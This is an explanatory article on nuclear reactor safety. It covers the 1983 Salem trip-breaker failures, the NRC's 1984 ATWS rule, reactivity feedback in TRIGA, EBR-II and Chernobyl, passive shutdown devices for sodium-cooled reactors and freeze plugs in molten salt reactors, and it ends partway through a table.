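The NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17, Supplement No. 3* (1980) told plants with the narrow connecting pipe to scram manually before air pressure fell low enough to open the valves. In January 1981 the agency ordered an automatic system that releases the remaining air when the pressure gets low. This turns a slow loss of air into a fast one, so the rods go in while the discharge volume still has room. The permanent redesign also improved the connection between the headers and the tank containing the level switches.

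### Salem: both breakers stayed closed

On February 25, 1983, Salem 1, a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor in New Jersey, was starting up at 12 percent power when the water in a steam generator fell low enough for the protection system to signal both trip breakers to open. The breakers stayed closed because their undervoltage attachments, which should open them when the coils lose power, had stuck.

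An operator tripped the reactor manually 25 seconds later, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, puts the delay at about 30 seconds. The manual switch also energized the shunt trip coils, which opened the breakers through a separate mechanism. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a 1983 NRC conference paper, describes the failures that month as the first at a US commercial plant to prevent an automatic scram on a valid signal.

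The same breakers had failed three days earlier, at 20 percent power. An operator saw the water level falling rapidly and manually tripped the reactor about three seconds after the automatic signal. Because the rods dropped almost on time, the failure of the automatic trip went unnoticed. Investigators concentrated on why the operator had tripped the reactor, and the plant restarted with both breakers defective.

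An undervoltage attachment had already stuck during a test at the Robinson plant in South Carolina in 1973. The next year, Westinghouse advised plants to clean and inspect the breakers, initially every six months. It also recommended occasional light lubrication with a dry or nearly dry product, and withdrew its earlier suggestion to use one containing mineral oil, which could collect dirt. Single breakers later failed at several plants, including twice at Salem. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the February failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance, and Lochbaum says the lubricating oil on the moving parts had in effect become glue.

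The low power made both events milder than they might have been. In an ATWS at full power with no operator action, pressure in a Westinghouse plant would exceed the accepted stress limit after about 100 seconds. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage by assuming a 10 percent chance that the operators would fail to trip the reactor. It then added the chances of inadequate boron injection, pressure relief or emergency feedwater:

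0.1 × (0.0099 + 0.0088 + 0.0043) ≈ 0.0023

That is 0.23 percent for each event, or 0.46 percent for the two together. The model did not adjust for low power, so it may overstate the risk.

### The automatic shunt trip

In July 1983 the NRC required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants to energize the shunt coil automatically whenever the protection system trips. Combustion Engineering plants already did this. The NRC later noted that, despite years of study, nobody had pursued this significant improvement to reduce the risk of ATWS.

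The shunt coil is an energize-to-actuate device, so the diversity the NRC added depends on a working power supply. If that supply is dead and the undervoltage attachment is stuck, neither coil opens the breaker. The NRC also required plants to test the coils independently, because testing them together could miss one of these faults, as the manual trip on February 22 had. Neither coil can open the breaker if the breaker itself jams.

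### The 1984 rule

By this time the NRC was choosing among three proposed ATWS rules. The staff wanted each plant to be evaluated individually. A proposal from former NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie emphasized programs to keep trip systems reliable, and a group of utilities proposed specific equipment for each type of reactor.

Minogue (1983) reports in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* that the most frequent public comment was that no rule was needed. Opponents of a rule argued that trip systems already had redundant parts and that the NRC could deal with plants like Salem individually. Minogue countered that common-cause failures could defeat redundancy and that transients occurred about ten times a year at each reactor, and recommended the utilities' approach with stricter requirements.

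The final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, took effect in 1984. eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* gives the rule's current text.

| Reactor type | Required equipment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All pressurized water reactors | A separate system that trips the turbine and starts auxiliary feedwater | Preserves and replaces water in the steam generators, so they can keep removing heat |
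| Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox | Also a second scram system | Cuts power to the rods if the main trip system fails |
| Boiling water reactors | Alternate rod injection, with its own valves to release the scram air | Inserts the rods if the ordinary trip system fails |
| Boiling water reactors | Automatic trip of the recirculation pumps | Reduces power quickly by slowing the flow through the core |
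| Boiling water reactors | Boron injection of a specified minimum capacity | Stops the chain reaction without rods |

The rule requires the second scram system and alternate rod injection to be independent of the main trip system from the sensor output onward. They may therefore share the main system's sensors, and a fault common to those sensors could disable both the main system and its backup. Much of the other equipment must start up to work, such as the pumps for boron injection and auxiliary feedwater.

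In December 1984, the NRC decided not to require a second scram system at Westinghouse plants, even though the breakers had failed at one of them. Minogue's paper had recommended proposing this requirement after Salem. Westinghouse plants generally have more pressure-relief capacity. The NRC also expected that heating the coolant would damp their chain reaction enough to limit the pressure for all but about 1 percent of the fuel cycle. At the other two makers' plants, the period without enough damping could last up to half the cycle.

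### The record since the rule

NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) reports no complete trip-system failure after 1984 in data that run to the late 1990s. Automatic scrams fell from about 4 per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 in 1997 and after, which by itself cut the expected frequency of ATWS by a factor of eight. The rule cost less than expected, largely because the new equipment caused fewer spurious trips than the NRC had assumed.

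Reliability estimates based directly on observed failures improved less. If Salem is counted as one failure, Westinghouse plants had one failure in 4,975 demands through 1983 and one in 10,182 through 1995, so the estimated failure rate fell from about 200 to 98 per million demands. The rate for boiling water reactors, including the Browns Ferry failure, fell from 190 to about 120. The component-model estimates given earlier are much lower, but they use only data from after both events.

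Lochbaum argues that the rule was "too little, too late." In this view, plants would have had fewer scrams anyway as they corrected early faults, and the NRC's orders after Browns Ferry and Salem improved reliability more than the rule did. The NRC's figures partly support this. Industry representatives reported that automatic scrams had already fallen from six per reactor in 1980 to four in 1983, and the agency found that reducing scrams lowered the risk more than the required mitigation equipment did. But much of that equipment exists to limit the damage from a failed scram, so a period without such a failure is little evidence of how well the equipment would work.

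Boiling water reactors still depend heavily on their operators. In the most severe type of ATWS that the NRC modeled for the rule, operators had about two minutes to start boron injection. Plants' own risk studies estimated the chance that operators would fail to start it at anywhere from 0.01 to 50 percent, although the plants had similar designs and training.

Breaker problems continued. In 1998 the NRC inspected maintenance programs at eight sites and found them generally adequate, though some needed attention. The agency also found a problem that nobody had considered when writing the rule. Fuel kept in the reactor longer could distort or build up more oxide, and some control rods then fell slowly or stopped before full insertion.

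## Negative reactivity feedback

If the control rods fail to drop, heat can still slow the chain reaction. Most reactors lose or absorb more neutrons as they get hotter, so a rise in power tends to limit itself. The NRC relied on this effect when it decided not to require a second scram system at Westinghouse plants.

A reactivity coefficient is the change in reactivity divided by the change that caused it, such as a change in fuel temperature or in the share of the coolant that is steam. If heating the fuel by 100 °C changes reactivity by −0.002, the fuel temperature coefficient is −0.00002 per °C. When a temperature coefficient is negative, heating lowers reactivity and cooling raises it. The power coefficient combines all the reactivity effects of a change in power.

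### How heat changes reactivity

Uranium-238 captures neutrons very strongly at certain energies, called resonances. The outer layer of a fuel pin absorbs most neutrons at these energies, so few reach the uranium deeper inside. As the fuel heats up, its nuclei vibrate faster and each resonance becomes lower and wider. The fuel then captures neutrons over a wider range of energies, and total captures rise. This effect, called Doppler broadening, is almost immediate because fission heats the fuel directly.

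Doppler feedback weakens as the fuel gets hotter. Qvist (2013), in *Safety and core design of large liquid-metal cooled fast breeder reactors*, gives a rule for oxide-fueled fast reactors in which the coefficient is inversely proportional to absolute temperature, so one degree of heating at 1,500 K has half the effect of one degree at 750 K. Doppler broadening also increases fission in plutonium-239, which can bring the total effect close to zero in a plutonium-rich core.

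Water expands when it heats, leaving fewer hydrogen atoms between the fuel pins to slow neutrons. Designers of water-cooled power reactors normally provide slightly less moderator than the ideal amount, so losing some lowers reactivity. In a core with too much water, the same expansion would raise reactivity at first. The coolant in pressurized water reactors also contains dissolved boron, a neutron absorber, and expanding water carries some of it out of the core, which weakens the feedback. The feedback is weakest early in the fuel cycle because the boron concentration is highest when the fuel is fresh.

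Steam bubbles, or voids, reduce reactivity as expansion does, but much more strongly. Tripping the recirculation pumps in a boiling water reactor reduces power because slower water boils more. A sudden rise in pressure is a hazard because it collapses bubbles and adds reactivity.

In a fast reactor, which has no moderator, thermal expansion provides much of the negative reactivity feedback. Hot fuel pins grow longer, which spreads out the fuel and lets more neutrons escape. The steel plate that supports the fuel assemblies also expands and moves them apart. Sodium coolant becomes less dense as it heats, which usually adds reactivity in the middle of a large core and removes it near the edges, where more neutrons leak out.

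The water-reactor figures below are rough textbook values for a boiling water reactor. The sodium-reactor figures come from the IAEA's *Passive Shutdown Systems for Fast Neutron Reactors* (2020) and are for an oxide-fueled version of Argonne's Advanced Burner Reactor design.

| Effect | Approximate size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler broadening, water reactor | −0.3 cents per °C of fuel temperature | Almost immediate |
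| Moderator heating, water reactor | −3 cents per °C of water temperature | Several seconds |
| Voids, water reactor | −15 cents per percentage point of steam | Several seconds |
| Doppler broadening and fuel lengthening, sodium reactor | −0.5 cents per °C | Almost immediate |
| Core widening, sodium reactor | −0.35 cents per °C | Seconds to minutes |
| Less dense sodium | +0.15 cents per °C | Seconds |

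### The TRIGA pulse

General Atomics designed the TRIGA, a small research reactor, around a fast negative coefficient. According to Simnad, Foushee and West (1976), in *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA Research Reactors*, the aim was that the power surge from a sudden insertion of all the available excess reactivity would end by itself before it damaged the core.

The fuel is an alloy of uranium and zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel and heats up with it. In an ordinary water reactor, the moderator heats up only after heat has passed through the fuel and its metal tube. Hydrogen bound in the hydride exchanges energy with neutrons in steps of about 0.14 electronvolts, several times the energy of a typical slow neutron. In hot fuel, more hydrogen atoms are vibrating and can pass a step of energy to a neutron. A neutron that gains energy this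 way is more likely to leave the fuel element without causing fission, and something else may then capture it.

The IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training text, gives a total temperature coefficient of reactivity of −0.000121 per °C for a core with steel-clad fuel. About 65 percent of this comes from neutrons escaping the fuel elements, 20 percent from leakage out of the core, and 15 percent from Doppler broadening.

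To produce a pulse, an operator fires a control rod out of the core. One of the IAEA's examples adds 1.994 dollars, well past prompt criticality. A dollar is worth about 0.007 in a TRIGA, so the reactivity above one dollar is 0.994 × 0.007, or about 0.0070. The fuel must heat up by this much to cancel it:

0.0070 / 0.000121 ≈ 58 °C

Power peaks at that point, but the fuel keeps heating because power is still very high. In the standard Nordheim-Fuchs model, which ignores delayed neutrons and any heat that leaves the fuel during the pulse, the temperature rises by the same amount again, for a total rise of about 115 °C. These are averages, and the hottest fuel heats up more. Prompt neutrons can no longer sustain the reaction, so power collapses to a low level maintained by delayed neutrons. A few seconds later, the reactor scrams automatically to shut off this remaining power.

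Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959) reported reactivity insertions of up to 0.016, a little over two dollars, in *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor*. Power peaked at 250 MW, a thousand times the steady limit of a typical small TRIGA. They detected no boiling, so heating of the fuel, not steam in the water, ended the pulse.

Even a TRIGA has a limit on pulse size, because a larger reactivity insertion makes the fuel hotter before the pulse ends. A safety analysis on file with the NRC therefore calculates the largest pulse that keeps the fuel below 1,100 °C.

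### A balance for fast reactors

A reactor with negative feedback settles where the separate reactivity changes add up to zero. Wade and Fujita (1989), in *Trends Versus Reactor Size of Passive Reactivity Shutdown and Control Performance*, showed that a few measurable quantities can indicate whether a fast reactor will safely reduce its own power after an accident without scram. Qvist writes the balance as:

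A(P − 1) + B(P/F − 1) + C·δT_in + δρ_ext = 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Reactor power as a fraction of full power |
| F | Coolant flow through the core as a fraction of full flow |
| δT_in | Change in the temperature of the coolant entering the core |
| δρ_ext | Reactivity added from outside, for example by moving a control rod |
| A | Reactivity change, from zero to full power, caused by the fuel becoming hotter than the coolant |
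| B | Reactivity change caused by the coolant's normal temperature rise through the core |
| C | Reactivity change per degree of inlet temperature |

A, B and C are all negative in a reactor with favorable feedback. Every term is zero at full power and flow with no disturbance.

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a 62.5 MW sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, is an example. In a loss of heat sink, the plant stops removing heat from the sodium, but the pumps keep sending sodium through the core. The sodium returns to the core hotter and heats the support plate and other core materials, which expand and reduce reactivity.

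When fission has stopped, P is practically zero, and so is P/F. No rods have moved, so δρ_ext is also zero. The balance becomes:

−A − B + C·δT_in = 0

δT_in = (A + B)/C

Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, give A + B as 0.30 dollars and C as 0.004 dollars per °F, leaving out the minus signs:

δT_in = 0.30 / 0.004 = 75 °F, or about 42 °C

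They also give C as 0.0022 dollars per °C, which does not match 0.004 dollars per °F. A Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree, so the correct figure is 0.004 × 1.8 = 0.0072 dollars per °C. Dividing by 1.8 instead gives the printed value, which would imply an inlet rise of 136 °C. Chang, Mohr and colleagues, in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, give about 0.007 dollars per °C, which supports the correction, and report that the reactor approached zero fission power at an inlet rise of 45 °C.

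EBR-II's sodium normally enters the core at 371 °C and leaves at 473 °C. Without fission, it would leave at almost the same temperature as it entered, about 413 °C, so the top of the core would be 60 °C cooler than at full power. Decay heat would then slowly warm the whole pool unless something removed it.

If the coolant pumps stop instead, the inlet temperature stays roughly constant at first. Setting P to nearly zero, but keeping the ratio P/F because flow has also become very small, gives:

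P/F = 1 + A/B

The coolant's temperature rise through the core is proportional to P/F, so a small A/B keeps the outlet temperature low. Qvist calculates that A/B must not exceed 0.67 in a typical sodium-cooled reactor for the outlet temperature to settle at or below 600 °C.

The balance gives the temperatures at which the reactor settles but doesn't give the peak temperatures before then. Qvist warns that it can be seriously wrong for about the first ten seconds after the pumps stop, when flow may fall faster than power. Marchaterre, Sevy and Cahalan, in *Integral Fast Reactor Concept Inherent Safety Features*, estimate that P/F must stay below about 4 to keep the sodium from boiling.

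### Why metal fuel does better when cooling fails

The metal alloy that Marchaterre and colleagues studied melts at about 1,110 °C, well below oxide fuel's melting point of about 2,750 °C, but it conducts heat about ten times as well (22 watts per meter per kelvin compared with 2.3). The center of an oxide pin must therefore be much hotter than the coolant to transfer the same heat, while a metal pin stays fairly cool throughout.

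As power falls, the fuel cools, which reverses the Doppler effect and adds reactivity. This keeps the chain reaction going until the coolant and structure become hot enough to compensate. Qvist estimates that oxide fuel returns roughly three times as much Doppler reactivity as metal fuel.

At least 85 percent of EBR-II's 0.30 dollars depends on the power-to-flow ratio, according to Planchon and colleagues. That makes B about −0.255 dollars and A at most −0.045 dollars. The table compares this core with a hypothetical one with A three times as large and everything else unchanged.

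| Event | EBR-II | With A tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of heat sink: inlet rise that stops fission | 42 °C | 54 °C |
| Loss of flow: final rise in outlet temperature | 18 °C | 54 °C |
| Control rod adds 10 cents: initial rise in power | 33% | 26% |
| Inlet cools by 10 °C: rise in power | 24% | 18% |

A large A is a disadvantage when cooling fails but an advantage when something adds reactivity. "More negative" is therefore not always safer.

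A is hard to calculate for metal fuel. The fuel swells in use until it presses against its steel tube, which stays close to the coolant temperature. Argonne's analysts assume that the tube then controls how much the fuel lengthens, so they leave fuel lengthening out of A. Qvist considers this assumption optimistic for loss of flow and loss of heat sink, where a small A makes the reactor look safer. He proposes using the larger value of A for those accidents and the smaller value for accidents that raise power.

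The IAEA warns that widespread boiling in the middle of a large oxide-fueled sodium reactor's core could add more than a dollar of reactivity, enough for prompt criticality. In simulations of one European design, a loss of heat sink without scram heated the reactor vessel until it lengthened and lowered the core away from the control rods, which had the same effect as pulling the rods out. The sodium boiled, and power surged about five to six minutes after the accident began.

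### What feedback cannot do

Feedback moves the reactor to a state in which reactivity is zero and the core produces as much heat as the plant removes. If some cooling remains, fission can therefore continue at low power for as long as the fuel lasts. Feedback also depends on heat. During startup, fission may be too weak to warm the core noticeably, and power can rise unchecked until the core warms.

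A reactor shut down by rising temperature can restart as it cools. The IAEA describes a simulation in which the Advanced Burner Reactor, fitted with an extra passive shutdown device, loses its heat sink. Fission stopped after about two hours, while decay heat continued to raise the temperature. After about 13 hours, decay heat fell below what the emergency cooling could remove, and the core began to cool. It became critical again after about 47 hours and settled at a power that matched the rate of heat removal. To keep such a reactor shut down when cold, operators still have to insert rods or another absorber.

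In many reactors, xenon-135 can also delay a restart. This fission product absorbs neutrons and builds up for several hours after a shutdown. As it decays, reactivity returns, even if the temperature has not changed.

Control rods can overwhelm feedback. If a rod added 30 cents of reactivity to EBR-II at full power, the balance predicts that power would double before the inlet temperature had time to change. Planchon and colleagues found that a rod moving out during their loss-of-flow tests could "easily overpower" the feedback and overheat the reactor, so they cut power to the motors that could withdraw the rods, while the scram system could still insert them.

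Designers can reduce this danger by limiting how much reactivity each rod can add. Metal fuel helps because it converts more uranium-238 into plutonium, so the core needs less spare reactivity to make up for the fuel it uses. But reactors with favorable feedback still rely on control rods. TerraPower's Natrium reactor, for example, will start with fuel much like EBR-II's and will control reactivity mainly with rods, according to *Technical Overview of Recent Developments in Small Modular Reactors* (2025).

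An automatic controller working as designed could also counteract feedback. If it withdrew rods to restore power after feedback had reduced it, it would add reactivity through δρ_ext and raise temperatures. Passerini, Ponciroli and Vilim (2017) studied this kind of interaction in sodium-cooled reactors in *Impact of Active Control on Passive Safety Response Characteristics*. A claim that a reactor is passively safe needs to cover the control system as well as the core.

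### Chernobyl

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite as the moderator and boiling water as the coolant. The graphite slowed most of the neutrons, while the water absorbed some of them. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so reactivity could rise.

The size and even the sign of this effect depended on the state of the core. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports calculations that losing all the coolant would remove about two dollars of reactivity from a core with fresh fuel, but add four to five dollars once the core reached its normal refueling pattern. The design documents had described the void coefficient as negative in both conditions. In normal operation the short-term power coefficient stayed negative, because other feedback outweighed the effect of the voids. At the time of the accident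 on April 26, 1986, both coefficients were positive.

The reactor was at low power for a test, with some of its automatic trips disabled. As the coolant pumps slowed, the share of steam in the coolant channels rose from a few percent to about 50 percent, according to the European Nuclear Society's *neutron kinetics*, which gives the void coefficient as about 0.0003 per percentage point of steam. A rise of 45 points would add 0.0135 to reactivity, or about two dollars even with uranium-235's relatively large delayed-neutron share. Doppler feedback was too weak to stop the surge.

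The control rods made matters worse. Most had a graphite displacer hanging below the absorber to keep water out of the space left by a withdrawn rod. This made each rod more effective over its full travel. But when a rod was fully withdrawn, its displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core and added reactivity there before the absorber could compensate. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with two or three seconds in a Westinghouse plant.

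An operator pressed the trip button at 1:23:40 a.m., and alarms for a rapid power rise came on three seconds later. Nuclear Engineering International describes two explanations of what started the surge. In one, the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water caused boiling that spread up through the core. In the other, the trip itself started the surge through the graphite displacers. Either way, the positive void coefficient meant that any surge would produce more steam and therefore more reactivity. After the accident, engineers changed the rods to remove the water gap below the displacers and increased the fuel's enrichment, which made the void coefficient less positive.

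## Devices that shut a reactor down by themselves

If the control rods of a large sodium-cooled reactor fail to drop, feedback may be too weak or too slow to protect the core, especially with oxide fuel, which adds a lot of reactivity as it cools. In a Japanese design for a 1,500 MW plant, the core could start to break up within 10 to 20 seconds of a pump failure, according to the IAEA's review of passive shutdown systems. Even if feedback stops the power rise, the sodium in most designs would still be hot enough to damage the vessel and pipes. Engineers have therefore proposed more than 200 devices that can reduce reactivity without a signal from the protection system.

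Such a device does not have to be extremely reliable by itself. The IAEA cites a goal for advanced reactors of less than one failed scram in 100 million demands, and puts the failure probability of the ordinary protection system at about one in a million. A backup that fails once in 100 demands would make up the difference:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

This multiplication assumes that the two systems fail independently. Suppose instead that 5 percent of the main system's failures have a cause, such as a distorted core, that also disables the backup:

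0.05 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

That is six times the goal. Making the backup ten times more reliable would lower it only to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. As with redundant trip channels, a different kind of device would help more.

| Device | Trigger | Response time | Reset | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie-point magnet | Sodium at about 660 °C in the Japanese design | Releases rods 12–13 seconds after the pumps fail (calculated) | Magnet can hold the rod again after cooling | Japanese plant design; related switches tested in Germany's KNK-II |
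| Flow-suspended rod | Flow below 50–60% of normal | 9–10 seconds from pump failure to full insertion (full-scale mock-up) | Drive lifts the rod | Russia's BN-800 |
| Gas expansion module | Loss of pump pressure | Follows the pumps as they slow down | Refills when the pumps restart | Fast Flux Test Facility, United States |
| Thermal expansion latch | Rise in outlet temperature | About 14 seconds (estimated) | Drive reconnects the latch in some versions | European prototype, not adopted |
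| Melting support | 660 °C with aluminum | About 5 seconds after sodium reaches that temperature (assumed) | None; staff must replace it | Design studies |

### Magnets that release when hot

Magnetic alloys lose their magnetism above a temperature called the Curie temperature. In the Japanese design, an electromagnet holds each backup control rod above the core, and a piece of such an alloy forms part of the magnetic circuit. An ordinary trip cuts the current and drops the rod. If the current stays on, hot sodium from the core heats the alloy until the magnet can no longer hold the rod.

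In a calculated loss of flow without scram, four of the five rods came loose after 11.9 seconds and the central one after 13.3 seconds. They then took about 1.5 seconds to fall most of the way into the core. The sodium peaked at 969 °C, and the calculation showed no widespread boiling. The IAEA gives boiling points of 930 to 960 °C for other designs, but the boiling point depends on pressure.

Part of the delay comes from the distance between the fuel and the magnet. Hot sodium took 1.3 seconds to reach the alloy, which then needed another 1 to 3.4 seconds to heat up, depending on the rod's position. Aizawa, Hiyama and colleagues stress that the device depends on guiding hot coolant to the magnet efficiently, which is done by a collar around the magnet called a flow collector. In *ナトリウム冷却高速炉の自己作動型炉停止機構（SASS）の実装に向けて*, a note on laboratory flow measurements, Yamasaki reports that coolant slows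 as it passes between the magnet's heat-collecting fins. Engineers need such measurements to check predictions of how quickly the alloy heats. In *Study on performance evaluation of Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS)*, Shimada, Kameyama and colleagues (2023) also tested the temperature response in sodium.

The Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Center in Germany reduced the delay by separating the temperature sensor from the magnet that holds the rod. Its switch, 38 millimeters wide and 208 millimeters long, sits directly above a fuel element. A magnetic force of 1.4 newtons holds up a 0.7-newton weight, which bridges two electrical contacts that carry the rod's holding current. When the sensor reaches about 600 °C, the magnetic force falls to 0.3 newtons, so the weight drops and interrupts the current.

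The switch has much less metal to heat than a whole rod magnet. Karlsruhe calculated that its sensor would reach 600 °C about 1.5 seconds after the coolant did, and measured another 0.45 seconds for the magnet to release the rod. Eight switches underwent an irradiation test in the KNK-II reactor. All still worked at the end, and their switching temperatures varied by no more than 4 °C.

An extra coil can lift the weight again, or drop it for a test if the coil's current is reversed. A fault that left this coil switched on could have held the weight up during an accident. The designers therefore fed the coil through a capacitor and a resistor, which allow only short pulses or a negligible steady current.

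A magnet that releases too easily is also a problem. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), France installed a similar system in its Phénix and Superphénix reactors, but the magnets lost holding force over time, and engineers feared that rods would drop unexpectedly. Japan later irradiated its own device in the Joyo test reactor to a neutron dose equivalent to 60 years of use.

Russian engineers have worked on a version with a permanent magnet, which needs no current. The magnet has to hold the rod firmly in normal operation and release it when the magnet gets hot. One mock-up could hold 8.2 kilograms at room temperature and 2.8 kilograms at 680 °C, so a rod lighter than 2.8 kilograms would not have dropped even at that temperature.

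### Rods held up by flowing sodium

A flow-suspended rod hangs in the upward flow of sodium and sinks when the flow can no longer support its weight. The BN-800, which reached full power in 2016, has three such rods, according to a brochure from its designer, Atomenergoproekt (2015). The rods sink at 50 to 60 percent of normal flow, so a reactor of this type can keep running on two of its three coolant loops.

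Two small prototypes spent 218 and 1,020 days in Russia's BR-10 research reactor. They dropped more than 150 times, including 20 times with the reactor at power, and never jammed. Their fall times were 1.14 and 0.67 seconds. This is encouraging but does not establish a failure rate of one in 100, because a device with that failure rate would still have about a 21 percent chance of completing 154 drops in a row:

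0.99¹⁵⁴ ≈ 0.21

The BR-10 rods also weighed only about 240 grams. The version for the larger BN-600 reactor weighed about 18 kilograms, and engineers tested it in a full-scale water rig. After a total pump failure, flow would take about 4 seconds to fall to the threshold, and the rod would need another 4.7 to 6.1 seconds to go in. According to the IAEA's review, the sodium leaving the core would stay below 720 °C, about 200 °C short of boiling.

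Restarting the pumps should not lift a fallen rod back out. In the BN-600 design, lifting it would take 11.5 liters of sodium per second through its channel, at least about twice the normal flow, so the rod stays down until its drive raises it. The BR-10 prototypes, however, floated back up at 40 to 48 percent of the reactor's normal flow.

These rods give no protection if the core overheats while the pumps keep running, as it could after a loss of heat sink or an unwanted control rod withdrawal. Deposits in the sodium channels can also change the flow at which the rods drop. The hardware needs maintenance too. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff replaced and upgraded one mechanism of the BN-800's passive protection system during a refueling outage.

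### Gas expansion modules

A gas expansion module is a hollow tube at the edge of the core, sealed at the top and open at the bottom, with gas trapped inside. It has no absorber and no moving solid parts. While the pumps run, their pressure compresses the gas and pushes sodium up the tube to a level above the fuel. This sodium scatters some escaping neutrons back into the core. When the pumps stop, the gas expands and forces the sodium down, so more neutrons escape.

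The Fast Flux Test Facility, a 400 MW oxide-fueled reactor in Washington State, used nine of these modules in tests that stopped its pumps without a scram. *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (Lucoff, 1987) reports that stopping the pumps in the subcritical reactor removed 1.31 dollars of reactivity, or about 14.5 cents per module. A three-dimensional calculation had predicted 19.2 cents per module, about a third too much. The apparent effect grew to about 1.6 dollars in tests from half power. The modules started to work sooner at higher temperatures, because hotter gas held the sodium closer to the top of the fuel.

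Restarting the pumps refills the modules and returns more than a dollar of reactivity. In a critical reactor, that would be enough for prompt criticality, so operators need to have control rods in place before they restart the pumps. A leak that let gas into the core could also add reactivity. The modules are least effective in the larger oxide-fueled reactors, where they are most needed, because they work only at the edge of the core and a smaller share of neutrons can reach the edge of a large core.

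### Absorbers released by melting or expansion

The French company AREVA proposed replacing the central fuel pin in some or all fuel assemblies with a tube that holds boron carbide pebbles above the fuel. An aluminum support melts at 660 °C and lets the pebbles fall. In most simulated pump failures, this shut the reactor down before the sodium boiled, but only if at least half of the assemblies had the device.

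In a Japanese concept called a lithium injection module, gas pressure drives liquid lithium-6, a strong neutron absorber, into the core after a seal melts. Injection takes 0.24 seconds, compared with up to 2 seconds for a falling rod. The seal material sets the trigger temperature, from 660 °C for aluminum to 1,240 °C for a copper-nickel alloy. The lithium cannot return by itself, so the reactor stays shut down when it cools, but an accidental release would also be permanent.

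Thermal expansion can open a latch without melting anything. A Korean design surrounds the rod's drive shaft with a steel sleeve 2.86 meters long that expands more than the shaft. For a temperature rise of 100 °C, the difference in length is:

0.000006 per °C × 100 °C × 2.86 m ≈ 1.7 mm

This small movement has to pull the rod away from its electromagnet, so a gap of about a millimeter must be enough for the magnet to release the rod.

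A German prototype called ATHENa used the expansion of sodium in a container with metal bellows to get about 1 millimeter of movement per degree, ten times as much as an ordinary drive shaft. It released the rod after a temperature rise of only 5 °C. If the rod jammed, further expansion could push it as far as 200 millimeters into the core with a force of about 10,000 newtons. A leak in the container would also release the rod, so the device would fail safe. Engineers built ATHENa for the European Fast Reactor project, which did not adopt it.

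Qvist's autonomous reactivity control system works like a thermostat. Liquid potassium above the fuel expands as it heats and pushes lithium up into the core, and the lithium moves back out when the potassium cools. The potassium's temperature lags that of the outlet sodium by slightly more than one second at full flow. As with ordinary feedback, the reactor is critical once the system settles.

### How the devices fail

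Devices that drop solid rods can all fail if the channel bends. The Japanese design includes a flexible joint to help its rods pass through a deformed channel. Its designers concluded that they need not consider a common-cause failure of the active and passive systems, because the passive trigger needs no signal from the protection system. That is reasonable for faulty electronics, but it doesn't rule out a jammed rod. The magnet's two release methods, by current and by temperature, act on the same backup rod, and a blocked channel could stop it in either case. Balls and liquids can get through some deformed channels that would stop a rod, although balls can jam or weld together.

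A latch can also stick if impurities from the sodium build up on it, or if the magnet and rod adhere to each other after the magnetism has gone. Radiation can make metal swell and narrow the magnetic gap, which strengthens the magnet's hold and can raise the release temperature. Engineers can measure each effect in a test rig, but it is much harder to reproduce heat, flow, radiation and aging together. The IAEA therefore recommends tests in both laboratories and reactors, with particular attention to uncertainty in the trigger.

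### The freeze plug in the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment

In a molten salt reactor, a freeze plug is a section of drainpipe in which cooling keeps the salt frozen. If the cooling stops, the plug should melt and let the liquid fuel run into a tank below.

The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, a small test reactor that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969, used frozen salt as a valve because no proven mechanical valve was available for the job. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) tested three versions, which all worked satisfactorily for 100 cycles, and chose the one with the simplest heater. The final valve was a 3.8-centimeter pipe, flattened for about 5 centimeters.

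While the reactor ran, heaters around the valve stayed at the setting that would melt the salt, but a stream of cooling gas kept the salt just frozen. Greenwood (2017) reports that the valve thawed in one to two minutes with active heating and in about ten minutes without it. Draining all the fuel took about 30 minutes, but the reactor shut down after losing only a small amount. Five tanks were available to store the salt.

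According to ORNL, early trials showed that the valves' air supplies and controls needed changes. Near the end of the program, a valve that isolated a drain tank cracked. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) attributes the crack to a modification that stiffened the air-cooling housing and kept the pipe from flexing as its temperature changed.

*A unique molten salt reactor feature*, a reliability study from Vanderbilt University, found that the valve was not fully passive because it relied on powered sensors, mechanical valves and other active parts. A failure in several of these could have impaired it. The study also found a possible tradeoff between making the plug thaw reliably and keeping it frozen reliably. In this system, though, engineers could have made accidental thawing less likely without much effect on the chance that the plug would fail to thaw.

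### Whether a plug can melt in time

A large power reactor leaves less time for a plug to melt. Tiberga, Shafer and colleagues (2019), in *Preliminary investigation on the melting behavior of a freeze-valve*, studied the Molten Salt Fast Reactor, a European concept that would produce 3,000 MW of heat and have 16 plugs. After a power failure, its structure could reach the damage temperature of 1,200 °C in 480 to 1,340 seconds, depending on the estimate. They used 1,000 seconds as the limit and calculated how long decay heat would take to melt a plug.

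The table gives their results for two versions of a plug cooled to 10 °C below its melting point. One fills the whole 20-centimeter pipe, and the other divides the salt among seven holes in a copper plate.

| Distance from plug to core | Single plug | Seven small plugs |
|---|---|---|
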